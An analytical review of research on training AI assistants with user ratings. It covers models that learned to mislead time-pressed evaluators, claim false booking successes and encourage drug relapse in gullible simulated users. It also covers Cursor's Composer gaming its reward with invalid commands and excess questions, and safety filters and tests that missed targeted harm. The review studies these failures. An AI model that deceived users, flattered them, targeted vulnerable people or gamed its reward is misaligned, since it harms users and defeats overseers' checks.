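In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) measured whether AI advice helped people choose stocks and what they thought of it. They recruited 64 people at a university and analysed the results of 60. Each participant played an investor described in a short text, such as a cautious one who wanted regular dividends. An AI adviser asked about the investor's preferences, then discussed four stocks, one at a time. The participant ranked the stocks and rated the adviser, then repeated the exercise with a second adviser.

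A financial expert had scored how well each stock suited each investor. The researchers compared the participants' rankings with the expert's, using a correlation that is 1 if the rankings are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. One group compared an adviser that ignored the investor's preferences with one that used them. The other group compared two advisers that used the preferences but had different personalities.

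| | Ignored preferences | Used preferences | Conscientious | Extroverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the expert's ranking | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| "The advisor understands my needs" (1 to 7) | 5.76 | 5.72 | 5.50 | 5.50 |
| Overall satisfaction (1 to 7) | 5.35 | 5.69 | 5.27 | 5.58 |
| Willingness to use the adviser (1 to 7) | 5.31 | 5.48 | 4.89 | 5.46 |

Participants gave the adviser that ignored their preferences almost the same score for understanding their needs as the one that used them. Of seven ratings, only the one for providing the necessary financial knowledge was significantly higher for the better adviser. With only 29 people in this group, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Satisfaction was also higher for the better adviser, but not significantly (p = 0.116).

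An adviser that used preferences could also do harm if it had misunderstood them. The correlation with the expert's ranking rose to 0.48 when the adviser had correctly identified more than half of the investor's preferences, but it was −0.23 when the adviser hadn't, so those participants tended to favour the less suitable stocks. The adviser sometimes invented preferences, but some participants also misinformed it because they confused growth stocks with value stocks. A client who doesn't know the difference is also unlikely to notice when the advice is based on the wrong one.

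Takayanagi and colleagues conclude that people preferred the extroverted adviser even though it gave worse advice. People were more willing to use it (p = 0.005), but the difference in satisfaction mentioned in the abstract was not significant (p = 0.179). The difference in advice quality is also uncertain, because it comes from 31 people who ranked only four stocks with each adviser. The experiment is better evidence that ratings can miss a difference in quality, as P5 requires, than that people actively prefer worse advice.

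### Ratings from a single session

In most of these experiments, people rated the answers at the end of one session, before they could have found out whether the advice was any good. This is a bigger problem for predicting engagement than for predicting thumbs ratings, which users of a real assistant can also give as soon as they have read the answer. People in Cheng's live chat said they would be more likely to return to the sycophantic chatbot, but they hadn't experienced the consequences of following its advice. Someone who loses a friend by refusing to apologise might blame the chatbot and stop using it, or might use it more for company.

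Experiments also collect a rating from every participant, whereas few users of a real assistant leave one. Those who do may be unusually pleased, or just in the habit of rating. We also have no simple way to convert half a point on a seven-point scale into a difference in thumbs-up rates, so we can't use Cheng's results in the formula for training with a drift penalty to predict how sycophantic a model would become.

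The experiments are also limited because they mostly compare a few kinds of answer that the researchers chose. Training can produce many others, including answers that are both tactful and correct, or ones that please users in ways nobody thought to test. The outcome can also depend on how developers use the scores. Sharma and colleagues measured how often an assistant went along with a user who had attributed a poem to the wrong poet. Claude 2 did this more often as it went through reinforcement learning. But when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies from an earlier model, the mistake became less common.

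## Experiments that train models on user feedback

Training a model on people's preferences may not make it worse, even if people prefer some bad answers to good ones, because the model can also learn the good qualities that people notice. To find out, researchers have to train a model on feedback they control and compare it with the original model. Several groups have done this with small models, usually with another language model simulating the user.

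### Evaluators against the clock

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training on human approval makes wrong answers harder to catch. They chose two tasks with known correct answers and had real people judge the models' answers.

In the first task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second task, a model wrote a program. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct, and could run it on their own tests. Evaluators in both tasks earned more for correct verdicts.

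For the passage task, Wen and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model, with two reward models. One was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts. For the programming task, there were too few human ratings to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study had usually written only two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem. This reward correlated with evaluators' verdicts almost as strongly as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.59 and 0.63).

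| Percent, before → after training | Passages, reward from judged arguments | Passages, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators' verdicts that were wrong | 42.9 → 58.5 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 31.3 → 45.7 |
| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted | 41.0 → 65.1 | 46.7 → 70.2 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

Approval rose by 6, 9 and 14 percentage points respectively, while correctness barely changed. The second row covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder problems can't explain the increase. In the first column, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance at choosing between the two answers. They tried at least as hard with the trained model, using the full three minutes on the passages both times and spending slightly longer on its programs than on the original's.

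The original and trained versions of the passage model both invented evidence, but the trained version's evidence was more convincing, and it was less likely to contradict itself. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its wrong programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote. In one example, its program passed 27 percent of the full set of tests and the original model's program passed 58 percent, but the evaluator could see the fault only in the original model's program.

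When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct, the models gave more correct answers, and their remaining wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. This suggests that the models didn't learn persuasion simply because small models find it easier to learn than reading or programming. They could have improved, but the human-like reward led them to persuasion instead.

This is strong evidence for P5, that scores fail to show the harm. P5 strictly requires answers to get worse, and these stayed about as correct as before, but anyone who relied on the evaluators would have accepted more errors. A technique that finds deliberately planted flaws from a model's internal activity did little better than chance here. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), which calls this study the closest earlier result to its own, interprets such failures as a sign that the detector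 doesn't transfer between tasks, in which case the model may still contain some signal that an answer is false.

### Rating the television after it arrives

Wen's evaluators had the evidence they needed to judge an answer but too little time to check it. Someone who asks a chatbot which television to buy has no evidence of whether the advice was good until the television arrives. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when the rating comes after that point rather than before.

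In their simulated shop, the chatbot can see a table with the price and eight features of each of three products. The customer can't see the features and has a requirement, such as an 8K screen. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, plays the customer. It questions the chatbot, decides which product to buy, if any, and says which of two such conversations it preferred. The researchers then train the chatbot on these preferences.

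Liang and colleagues simulate a delayed rating by adding a step before the simulated customer states a preference. In this step, the larger model simulates what happens after the purchase, and the customer's preference takes that outcome into account. For example, the customer may learn that the screen is not 8K. The chatbot can raise the customer's hopes, but it can't affect the simulated outcome if the larger model isn't given the chatbot's statements. Liang and colleagues argue that the method therefore removes the incentive to mislead, even when the larger model makes mistakes.

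Each purchase also received a score for its actual value to the customer. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying an unsuitable product scores −1. The score for a suitable product is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying 500 euros when 400 would have been enough scores 0.8.

Training Llama-2-7B on immediate ratings steadily raised simulated satisfaction but pushed the real value below zero, so customers would have done better to buy nothing. In one example, the chatbot said that two televisions had 8K screens when none did. Training on delayed ratings raised both satisfaction and value. Immediate ratings had the same effect on Llama-3-8B chatbots that recommended restaurants or university courses.

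Liang and colleagues then had 200 people each shop with one of two chatbots, both also built on Llama-3-8B. Participants rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on delayed ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
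| Regret rate (percent) | 64 | 23 |

A company that looked only at the first row would have seen no reason to prefer one chatbot to the other. This supports P5 as well as P3, the prediction about shortfalls that surface late. The two chatbots differed only in whether the simulated customer knew the outcome, so the timing of the feedback must have caused the difference in quality. The evidence for P3 would be even stronger if real customers had also supplied the feedback for training.

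The delay in this experiment is also easy to deal with, because the buyer of a television soon finds out its resolution. If a user asks whether a mole needs a doctor's attention, the simulator would need the correct diagnosis, which is what the user wants to find out. Participants who bought nothing also learned nothing new before their second rating, so a chatbot that wrongly talked them out of a good purchase would not have been rated lower for it. Prendergast's officials similarly escape blame when they approve a claim they should have refused.

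### Two percent of users

The model had no information about the individual evaluators of the passages and programs, so it could only learn tricks that worked on evaluators in general. But an assistant often has a good deal of information about the person who will rate it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what a model does with that information.

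The researchers mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model that had already been through safety training. Another copy of the model played the users, except in one setting, where GPT-4o-mini did. After each reply, the simulated user gave a rating from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the model on these with a method that needs only single answers labelled good or bad, which is the form thumbs data take. They then collected new conversations with the updated model and repeated the process.

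| Setting | The user's situation | What training produced |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants to do something harmful, such as gamble or relapse | Encouragement |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails out of sight | False claims of success, or attempts to put the user off |
| Advice on an action | Is unsure whether to try something risky | Advice that leaves out the drawbacks |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals an opinion | Strong agreement, however extreme the opinion |

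Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. GPT-4o-mini judged most of this behaviour from the conversations, while the simulation recorded whether users took the risky action. The Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, changed in the same way.

At first every simulated user rewarded harmful encouragement, which is unrealistic for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore split the therapy users into a "gameable" group that gave good ratings to such encouragement and a group that did not. A short profile described each user's character to the model, and the gameable users' profiles implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and still treated everyone else properly.

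In one pair of conversations, a model trained with 10 percent gameable users gave opposite advice depending on the user's profile. The user, a restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days, asked whether a small amount would get him through the week. The model urged him to take it when his profile described him as dependent on the chatbot, but encouraged him to stay clean when the profile said he was open to other ways of managing stress. The researchers had also asked the model to write out its reasoning before answering. In the harmful case, the reasoning presented the drug as good for him, so even someone who read it would have found an appeal to his welfare.

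The simulation by Williams and colleagues is the most direct test of P4, the prediction that assistants target the clients who judge least well. But the model was responding to how users rated, and gullibility only helped it predict their ratings. In another version, it could predict ratings only from the user's favourite colour, and it learned to encourage users who liked red. P4 therefore also requires that the people who judge worst are the ones who reward harmful answers. Williams and colleagues built this into their simulation, but in Cheng's experiments, groups of real people did not differ significantly in how much they preferred sycophantic replies.

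### Users who don't say what they want

User profiles make it easy for a model to target gameable users. When Williams and colleagues removed the profiles and gave both groups identical opening messages, the model had to identify the gameable users during the conversation. With equal numbers in each group, it behaved harmfully in 75 percent of its conversations with gameable users and in 20 percent of its conversations with users who would never have rewarded harmful advice.

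*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examined this spillover more closely. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another 2024 model, to give emotional support to simulated users and rewarded it based on the users' emotional reactions. They varied the share of users who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, from 0 to 50 percent. They then tested the trained models on 1,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, half of them written by people the community had judged to be in the wrong.

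The original model sided with 34 percent of the people who were in the wrong. This figure barely changed after training with no validation-seekers, but rose by 3 to 4 percentage points for each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers. The model also sided with more of the people who were in the right, and it distinguished between the two groups about as well as before.

Asking for honesty hardly helped. When a post by someone in the wrong ended with a request to be told so, support still rose by 11 points, compared with 13 points without the request. Like the knowledgeable users in the padding example, these users got worse advice because of what other users had rewarded.

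When Zhang and colleagues let the model see during training what each user wanted, it targeted validation-seekers instead. It took their side at least 96 percent of the time, whether or not they were in the wrong, and became more critical of other users. Together with the 2 percent result, this fits the theory behind P4 well. Assistants that remember past conversations have more information about each user, which should make targeting more likely than a general decline.

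### Filters and standard tests

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to prevent the harm. The first was to mix standard safety examples into each round of training. Even when these made up three-quarters of the data, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the therapy setting.

The second was to have GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove the harmful ones before training. The researchers tried four versions, including one that used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the false claims of success, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. The filter's input showed that the tool had failed, and its instructions classed hiding errors as deceptive, yet it missed many of these subtler attempts. In the therapy and politics settings,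 the filter removed most of the obvious harm, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that remained. GPT-4o-mini is weak by current standards, and a stronger filter might do better.

Standard tests mostly failed to detect the harmful behavior that models learned in training. Williams and colleagues ran a test for toxic language and two of Sharma's sycophancy tests, one with quiz questions where the user suggests an answer and one with feedback on work that the user likes or dislikes. Even the most harmful models often scored about the same as before training. When only 2 percent of users were gameable, training made no difference to the scores. Models trained with added safety examples looked safer on these tests but were no safer with vulnerable users.

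These tests failed because they contain nothing that identifies a gameable user, so they never trigger the harmful behaviour. Reading ordinary conversations would not be reliable either. If 2 percent of conversations involve a gameable user, a random sample of 100 has a 13 percent chance of containing none. Tests can also miss harm that isn't targeted. Zhang's main models treated everyone worse, and the share of cases in which they sided with someone who was in the wrong rose by 6 to 25 points, but their scores on Sharma's tests changed by no more than about 4 points. A model can become much more willing to excuse a user's behaviour without becoming more likely to accept a wrong quiz answer.

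### Users made to be gamed

Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward harmful answers, so it may seem unsurprising that training on those rewards produced harmful answers. They accept that parts of the simulation are unrealistic. For instance, the booking tool always fails, and users who take a risky action have a good experience and then give higher ratings.

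Williams and colleagues reply that they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not how often it would. Two percent of users was enough to produce it, so only a small minority of real users would need to rate in this way. Some might, because they enjoy validation, don't foresee the consequences or can't see what the chatbot did. Williams and colleagues also point to Wen's study, in which training led a model to mislead real people. The result was not guaranteed, because the original model rarely behaved harmfully and training could reinforce only the replies it produced.

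This is a good argument that P4 is possible, but it does not show that P4 is likely. Real feedback can be gamed. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes a production chatbot, rejected direct training on predicted thumbs-up partly because users tend to click at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. But real users click far less often than simulated ones, who rate every reply. At Meta's rate of about one heart per thousand messages, a group making up 2 percent of users would leave about 20 hearts in a million messages, or 2,000 in the hundred million that its training set represented. Nobody has shown whether that is enough for a model to learn to target that group.

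Simulated users also differ from real ones. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, had GPT-4o imitate 530 people and compared its judgments with theirs. The simulated users ranked the models in roughly the same order overall, but they predicted individual judgments poorly and varied much less than the real people did. Simulations may therefore show reasonably well how training on everybody's ratings changes a model, but less well whether the model can pick out a few unusual people.

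In the same study, Kirk and colleagues trained two versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ratings that 1,500 people from 75 countries had given chatbot answers two years earlier. When 530 of those people returned and talked to several models without knowing which was which, they preferred the two trained versions to the original. Those versions were more sycophantic and wordier, and they did more to build a relationship with the user. The original had already been through Meta's own preference training, so these increases came on top of any effect of that training.

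This makes P2, agreement with the client, likely and not just possible, because the feedback was real and real people preferred the result. It gives weaker support to P1, excess work, because a wordier answer isn't necessarily longer than the user needs. Neither result shows that users were worse off. One of the two models adapted to each person's own past ratings, about 46 per person on average, but it was only slightly more popular than the model trained on everyone's ratings, so the comparison doesn't suggest that a few dozen ratings are enough for a model to exploit an individual's weaknesses.

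P5 seems likely for work that raters can't check in the time they have, since Wen's Chatbot Arena run used real people both to provide the training votes and to judge the results. P3 is likely at least where an assistant can see facts that the user will learn only later, though the evidence for it still relies on training with simulated feedback.

All the models trained in these experiments date from 2023 or 2024, and most have seven or eight billion parameters. A more capable model is more likely to earn approval by being right, which would reduce the harm, but it may also be better at predicting what a particular user wants to hear.

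## Ratings and engagement in deployed assistants

The training experiments used small models and mostly simulated users. Companies can train much larger assistants on the reactions of millions of real people, but they decide how much to publish. OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and two smaller companies, Chai Research and Cursor, have each described results from a deployed product.

### The GPT-4o update

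On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and it completed the release on Friday. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it started to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

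OpenAI published two explanations. In the earlier and shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had wanted to improve the model's default personality but had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

OpenAI described the training in its second explanation, on 2 May. The update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, ChatGPT's memory of the user and more recent data. One change was an additional reward signal based on thumbs data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Thumbs data probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases, although OpenAI had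 no evidence that it does so in general.

When a model is trained with a drift penalty, changes that look harmless individually can add up. Suppose, with invented figures, that the primary signal scores a flattering answer 0.1 lower than an honest one, the penalty's weight (beta) is 0.05, and the model starts out giving each answer equally often. After training, it flatters 12 percent of the time. A change that raises the flattering answer's relative score by 0.05 increases this to 27 percent, which testers might overlook. Three such changes together increase it to 73 percent.

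We can't tell from this episode how much of the sycophancy came from thumbs data. OpenAI did not publish the weight of the new signal or compare the update with a version trained without it, and it called its diagnosis an early assessment. In its first explanation, OpenAI also described thumbs data as one of the usual ways it teaches its models, so it is unclear how much of the signal was new.

The decision to launch is better evidence, and it supports P5, the prediction that scores fail to show the harm. OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no test before launch measured it. Some expert testers, who talk to each new model at length, said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their unease against the users' approval and launched the model, a decision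 it later described as "the wrong call".

User feedback may also have helped OpenAI discover the mistake, since it was one of the signals the company monitored that weekend. OpenAI has not said which signals changed its mind, and written complaints may have mattered more than thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users can see flattery in the text of a reply, so the fact that they objected to it within days doesn't mean they would have noticed worse advice about their taxes.

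### Hearts and goodbyes at Meta

Meta's live test isolates the effect of training on users' heart ratings, because Han and colleagues varied only the weight on predicted hearts when they trained the three versions of the chatbot.

| Weight on users' hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per 100,000 replies | about 100 | 110 | 128 |
| Change in helpfulness score (percent) | – | −4 | −16 |
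| Replies containing "bye" (percent) | 0.72 | 2.0 | 2.8 |

The version that received the most hearts had the lowest helpfulness score. Safety scores also fell in both versions trained on hearts.

This is some of the strongest evidence for P5, because the users and their ratings were real and the versions differed only in the weight given to hearts. But the helpfulness score is itself a prediction of what annotators would prefer, and annotators can miss the same faults as users. Han and colleagues also found that hearts and helpfulness mostly went together, so the decline in helpfulness doesn't prove that users reward unhelpful answers. Hearts and safety, however, tended to conflict. They attribute the decline in helpfulness to a limited optimisation budget, since putting more weight on one goal in training leaves less capacity for the others.

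Most visibly, replies became more cheerful and contained more exclamation marks. The number of hearts rose most in role play, relationship support and casual companionship.

The model also learned to say goodbye. People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to have one in the training data. In one example, the trained chatbot answered a greeting by saying that it had been nice chatting. In another, it repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, though many of the missing questions may have been of little use, such as "How can I help you further?"

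Han and colleagues noticed the goodbyes because they look absurd, but a decline in accuracy would have been harder to spot. Their manual review found that people often gave hearts to factual answers they thought were correct, but the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones. It also gave low scores to some justified refusals, much as patients in California marked down doctors who denied their requests. Filtering unsafe examples out of the training data barely helped, so the team relied on the separate safety reward to counteract this bias.

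Average reply length barely changed, rising 1 percent at the lower weight and falling 2 percent at the higher one. Meta had made sure beforehand that its reward model had little preference for length, so the test cannot show whether P1, the prediction of excess work, holds when users' liking for long answers reaches the reward. The result does suggest that developers can remove a bias they know about.

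### Longer conversations at Chai

Chai Research, which runs a platform for social chatbots, rewarded engagement instead. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a reward model trained on labels derived automatically from users' interactions. The chatbot generated several candidate replies, and the reward model rejected those with low scores. This improved engagement without retraining the chatbot on it. The chatbot was based on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that is tiny by current standards.

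In A/B tests on groups of 10,000 new daily users, the method made the average conversation up to 70 percent longer and increased user retention by more than 30 percent. Meta's chatbot, which was trained on heart reactions, had started to end conversations too early. The two companies had rewarded different signs of user satisfaction, with opposite effects on conversation length.

Longer conversations and more frequent returns don't show whether Chai's users were better off. Many of them presumably wanted company or entertainment, and for them a longer chat may have been better. The result is more worrying for advice, where the same filter could favour replies that leave out a step. Chai's figures show that this kind of selection can strongly affect engagement, but not whether the extra conversation comes from incomplete answers.

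### Code that programmers can reject

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has trained two products on users' reactions. The first, Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing a key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

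0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Making a suggestion therefore raises the model's expected reward only if the chance of acceptance is above 25 percent. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also depends on the size of the suggestion.

After this training, Tab made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions stayed about the same (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so almost all of the suggestions that disappeared were ones programmers would have rejected.

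Training Cursor's Tab on user reactions reduced excess work, the opposite of what P1 predicts for credence goods. Tab's suggestions don't meet P1's condition because a programmer can usually see right away that a suggestion is unwanted. Cursor also penalized rejected suggestions. If it had only rewarded accepted ones, Tab would have gained by making suggestions all the time. Thumbs data contain no comparable penalty for an unneeded paragraph unless the user dislikes it enough to click thumbs down.

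Cursor's second product, Composer, carries out whole coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor turns users' responses into rewards and releases a new version of Composer as often as every five hours. In an A/B test, Composer's edits were 2.28 percent more likely to remain in the user's code, and users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Cursor reported these figures itself, without margins of error.

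Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores. One was to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Composer works by issuing commands, for example to read a file, and Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid command, so these failures never counted against Composer. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

The second trick was harder to distinguish from good behaviour. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Asking is often right, but the reward did nothing to discourage asking too often. Composer's rate of editing would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not noticed the trend and changed the reward. Like the honest mechanic who avoids replacing engines, Composer avoided work that could hurt its record, but it did so because of how Cursor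 computed the score rather than what users believed.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to cheat than a simulated environment because they are trying to get something done, and that each attempt to game the reward therefore works like a bug report. This argument is good when failures annoy users or show up in a chart. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it improves the model by definition. With credence goods, it is unclear whether any reward based on user reactions can capture what users want. For example, an edit with a security hole may remain in the code for years, and Cursor's measure would count it as a success.

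Composer currently gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Cursor expects future agents to work for longer before they return to the user, who would then judge finished work. Judging finished work should expose some of the shortfalls that P3 covers, but only those that appear before the user responds.

### What Claude's users approved of

The live tests at Meta, Chai and Cursor recorded how users reacted, but not whether advice on personal matters was good. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined the quality of such advice in conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. Sharma also led the 2023 study of misconceptions, and two of the four researchers on the 2026 paper worked at Anthropic.

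The researchers looked for three risks. A conversation could distort the user's beliefs, for instance if Claude agreed that the neighbours were spying on them. It could distort their value judgments if they let Claude decide who was in the right, and their actions if they let it make personal decisions, such as what to write to a partner. The researchers call these distortions "potential" because a transcript seldom shows what happened to the user afterwards.

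The main sample was 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical requests, and a stronger Claude model graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95 percent of its grades were within one level of a human's, a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

To study ratings, the researchers used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. They compared the thumbs-up rate in risky conversations with the average for all rated conversations. The frequencies in the table come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

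| What the conversation could distort | Severe cases | Thumbs-up rate, moderate or severe cases | Thumbs-up rate when distortion seemed to have occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgments | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | Above average | Below average |

Severe cases were rare, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 with a severe risk of distorting beliefs. Risk was concentrated in personal matters. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with less than 1 percent of those on software development.

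The higher ratings for risky conversations support P2 (agreement with the client) and P5. When Claude risked distorting beliefs, it most often did so by validating what the user already thought, and rarely by making up false information. Users usually asked for the validation and then built on it. The ratings were higher across all topics, so they don't just reflect a tendency to rate personal conversations well.

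Ratings fell below average when users seemed to have acted on Claude's advice or adopted its value judgments. Some had sent a message Claude wrote and immediately regretted it. But users who had come to believe something false continued to give high ratings, as we would expect with a credence good.

The evidence for this contrast is weaker than it looks, because part of the difference in ratings comes from how the researchers sorted the conversations. They identified the cases from what users said. The signs of a distorted action often included regret, and people who regret a conversation will naturally rate it badly. The signs of a distorted belief included remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which come from pleased users.

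A more basic objection is that advice can carry a risk of distortion and still be good. For a later test, Sharma and colleagues published a pair of replies to an overwhelmed user who has a deadline, hasn't eaten and asks the assistant to decide what to do next. One reply tells the user to stop and eat. The other gives the same advice but leaves the decision to the user. Their grader classed the first reply as disempowering, but a hungry person could reasonably prefer it. High ratings for decisive advice are therefore weaker evidence against thumbs data than high ratings for confirming a persecution theory.

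The study also found more risk of distortion, and more signs that it had occurred, in conversations with vulnerable users. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. The result for vulnerable users resembles P4, the prediction that the clients who judge least well get the worst treatment. But people in a crisis also ask different questions, and testing P4 requires comparing users who ask the same thing.

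### Do developers have to reward what users like?

Sharma and colleagues do not claim that Claude behaved this way because Anthropic trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They later tested the kind of reward model that developers use instead of raw ratings. They wrote 360 prompts to draw out disempowering answers and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each. They then selected replies using a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

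Choosing the highest-scoring reply from more candidates barely changed the share of disempowering replies, although we would expect an increase based on users' ratings. A developer can therefore build a reward without the bias in thumbs data, though this one did little to discourage disempowering replies. The prompts were artificial and the grader was inconsistent, so the test could have missed a small effect in either direction.

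Sharma and colleagues note that training now often also includes synthetic examples based on written principles, which should reduce the influence of user ratings, although human feedback is still central.

### Since the rollback

The GPT-4o episode can support an optimistic view. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days after it started releasing it, explained publicly what had gone wrong and changed how it approves new versions. It promised to treat problems such as deception and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and give more weight to hands-on testing.

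These rules address the failure directly, because in April users' approval had outweighed the testers' judgment. But they are a company's promises about decisions outsiders can't see. They would also mainly catch problems testers can sense, and a model can give worse legal advice without feeling any different to talk to.

In its first explanation, OpenAI said it would revise how it collects feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This should help when users learn how the advice turned out, as the television buyers did in the experiment with delayed ratings, but it would help less when they never find out. Claude users who had apparently acted on false beliefs were still satisfied afterwards, so a later survey might have recorded the advice as a success.

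There is less public evidence on whether assistants have become less sycophantic. Anthropic wrote in its summary that rates of sycophantic behaviour had been declining across model generations but had not reached zero. The summary gave no figures, so the size of the decline is unclear.

The same summary reports a trend in the other direction. Among conversations that users rated, the share with a moderate or severe risk of distortion grew between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025. The sharp rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the share kept growing for several months, so the new models are unlikely to be the only cause.

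People may have become more willing to discuss personal problems with Claude, and better models may also have given users fewer basic failures to complain about, which would leave risky conversations as a larger share of those rated. A shift towards personal topics can't explain the whole increase in risk, because risk also rose within those topics.

A decline in measured sycophancy would be good news, but standard tests can miss harmful behaviour. In the experiments with simulated users, models that had learned to encourage harmful behaviour or excuse bad conduct scored about the same as before on these tests. About 60 percent of the conversations in the December sample were with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so we can't use them to judge how assistants released since then behave. A better test would repeat Meta's comparison with a current assistant, varying only the weight on user ratings, and have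 experts judge the advice without knowing which version gave it.

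## Whether the lack of a profit motive changes the prediction

Most of the human experts who mistreated clients in the field experiments stood to make money by it. An assistant keeps no fee and is no better off later for having pleased a user. A mechanic also understands what he stands to gain, so he can inflate the bill as soon as a customer mentions insurance. If experts cheat for money, premise 6 of the argument (that reward in training shapes a model much as income shapes an expert) looks doubtful.

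Training on user ratings makes highly rated answers more likely whether or not the model has any motive to seek high ratings. Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye because people often leave a heart as they end a conversation, though it is hard to think of a motive the chatbot could have had for leaving. A chain of garages could have a similar effect on its workforce by dismissing the mechanics with the lowest customer scores every month and hiring people who work like those with the highest. After a few years, its mechanics would do whatever customers score highly, even if they all earned a fixed salary and thought of themselves as honest.

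This reply saves premise 6 only for behaviour that ratings favour, and a fee can reward other things as well.

| Prediction | If the expert earns a fee | If only the rating counts |
|---|---|---|
| P1, excess work | Extra work pays even when the client doesn't care about it | Extra work pays only if the client likes it |
| P2, agreement with the client | Agreement pays if it wins a sale or a return visit | Agreement pays whenever the client rates it above correction |
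| P3, shortfalls that surface late | The expert saves time and parts | A shortfall pays only if the answer looks better for it |
| P4, targeting | Clients who can't judge, or don't mind the cost, are the most profitable | Each group gets whatever it tends to rate highly |

P5, the prediction that scores fail to show the harm, is about the scores themselves and does not depend on anyone charging a fee. P6 needs some adapting to apply to models. A garage that is not paid if the leak returns has a reason to fix it properly, but a bad outcome affects a model only if the developer lowers the reward for the answer that caused it.

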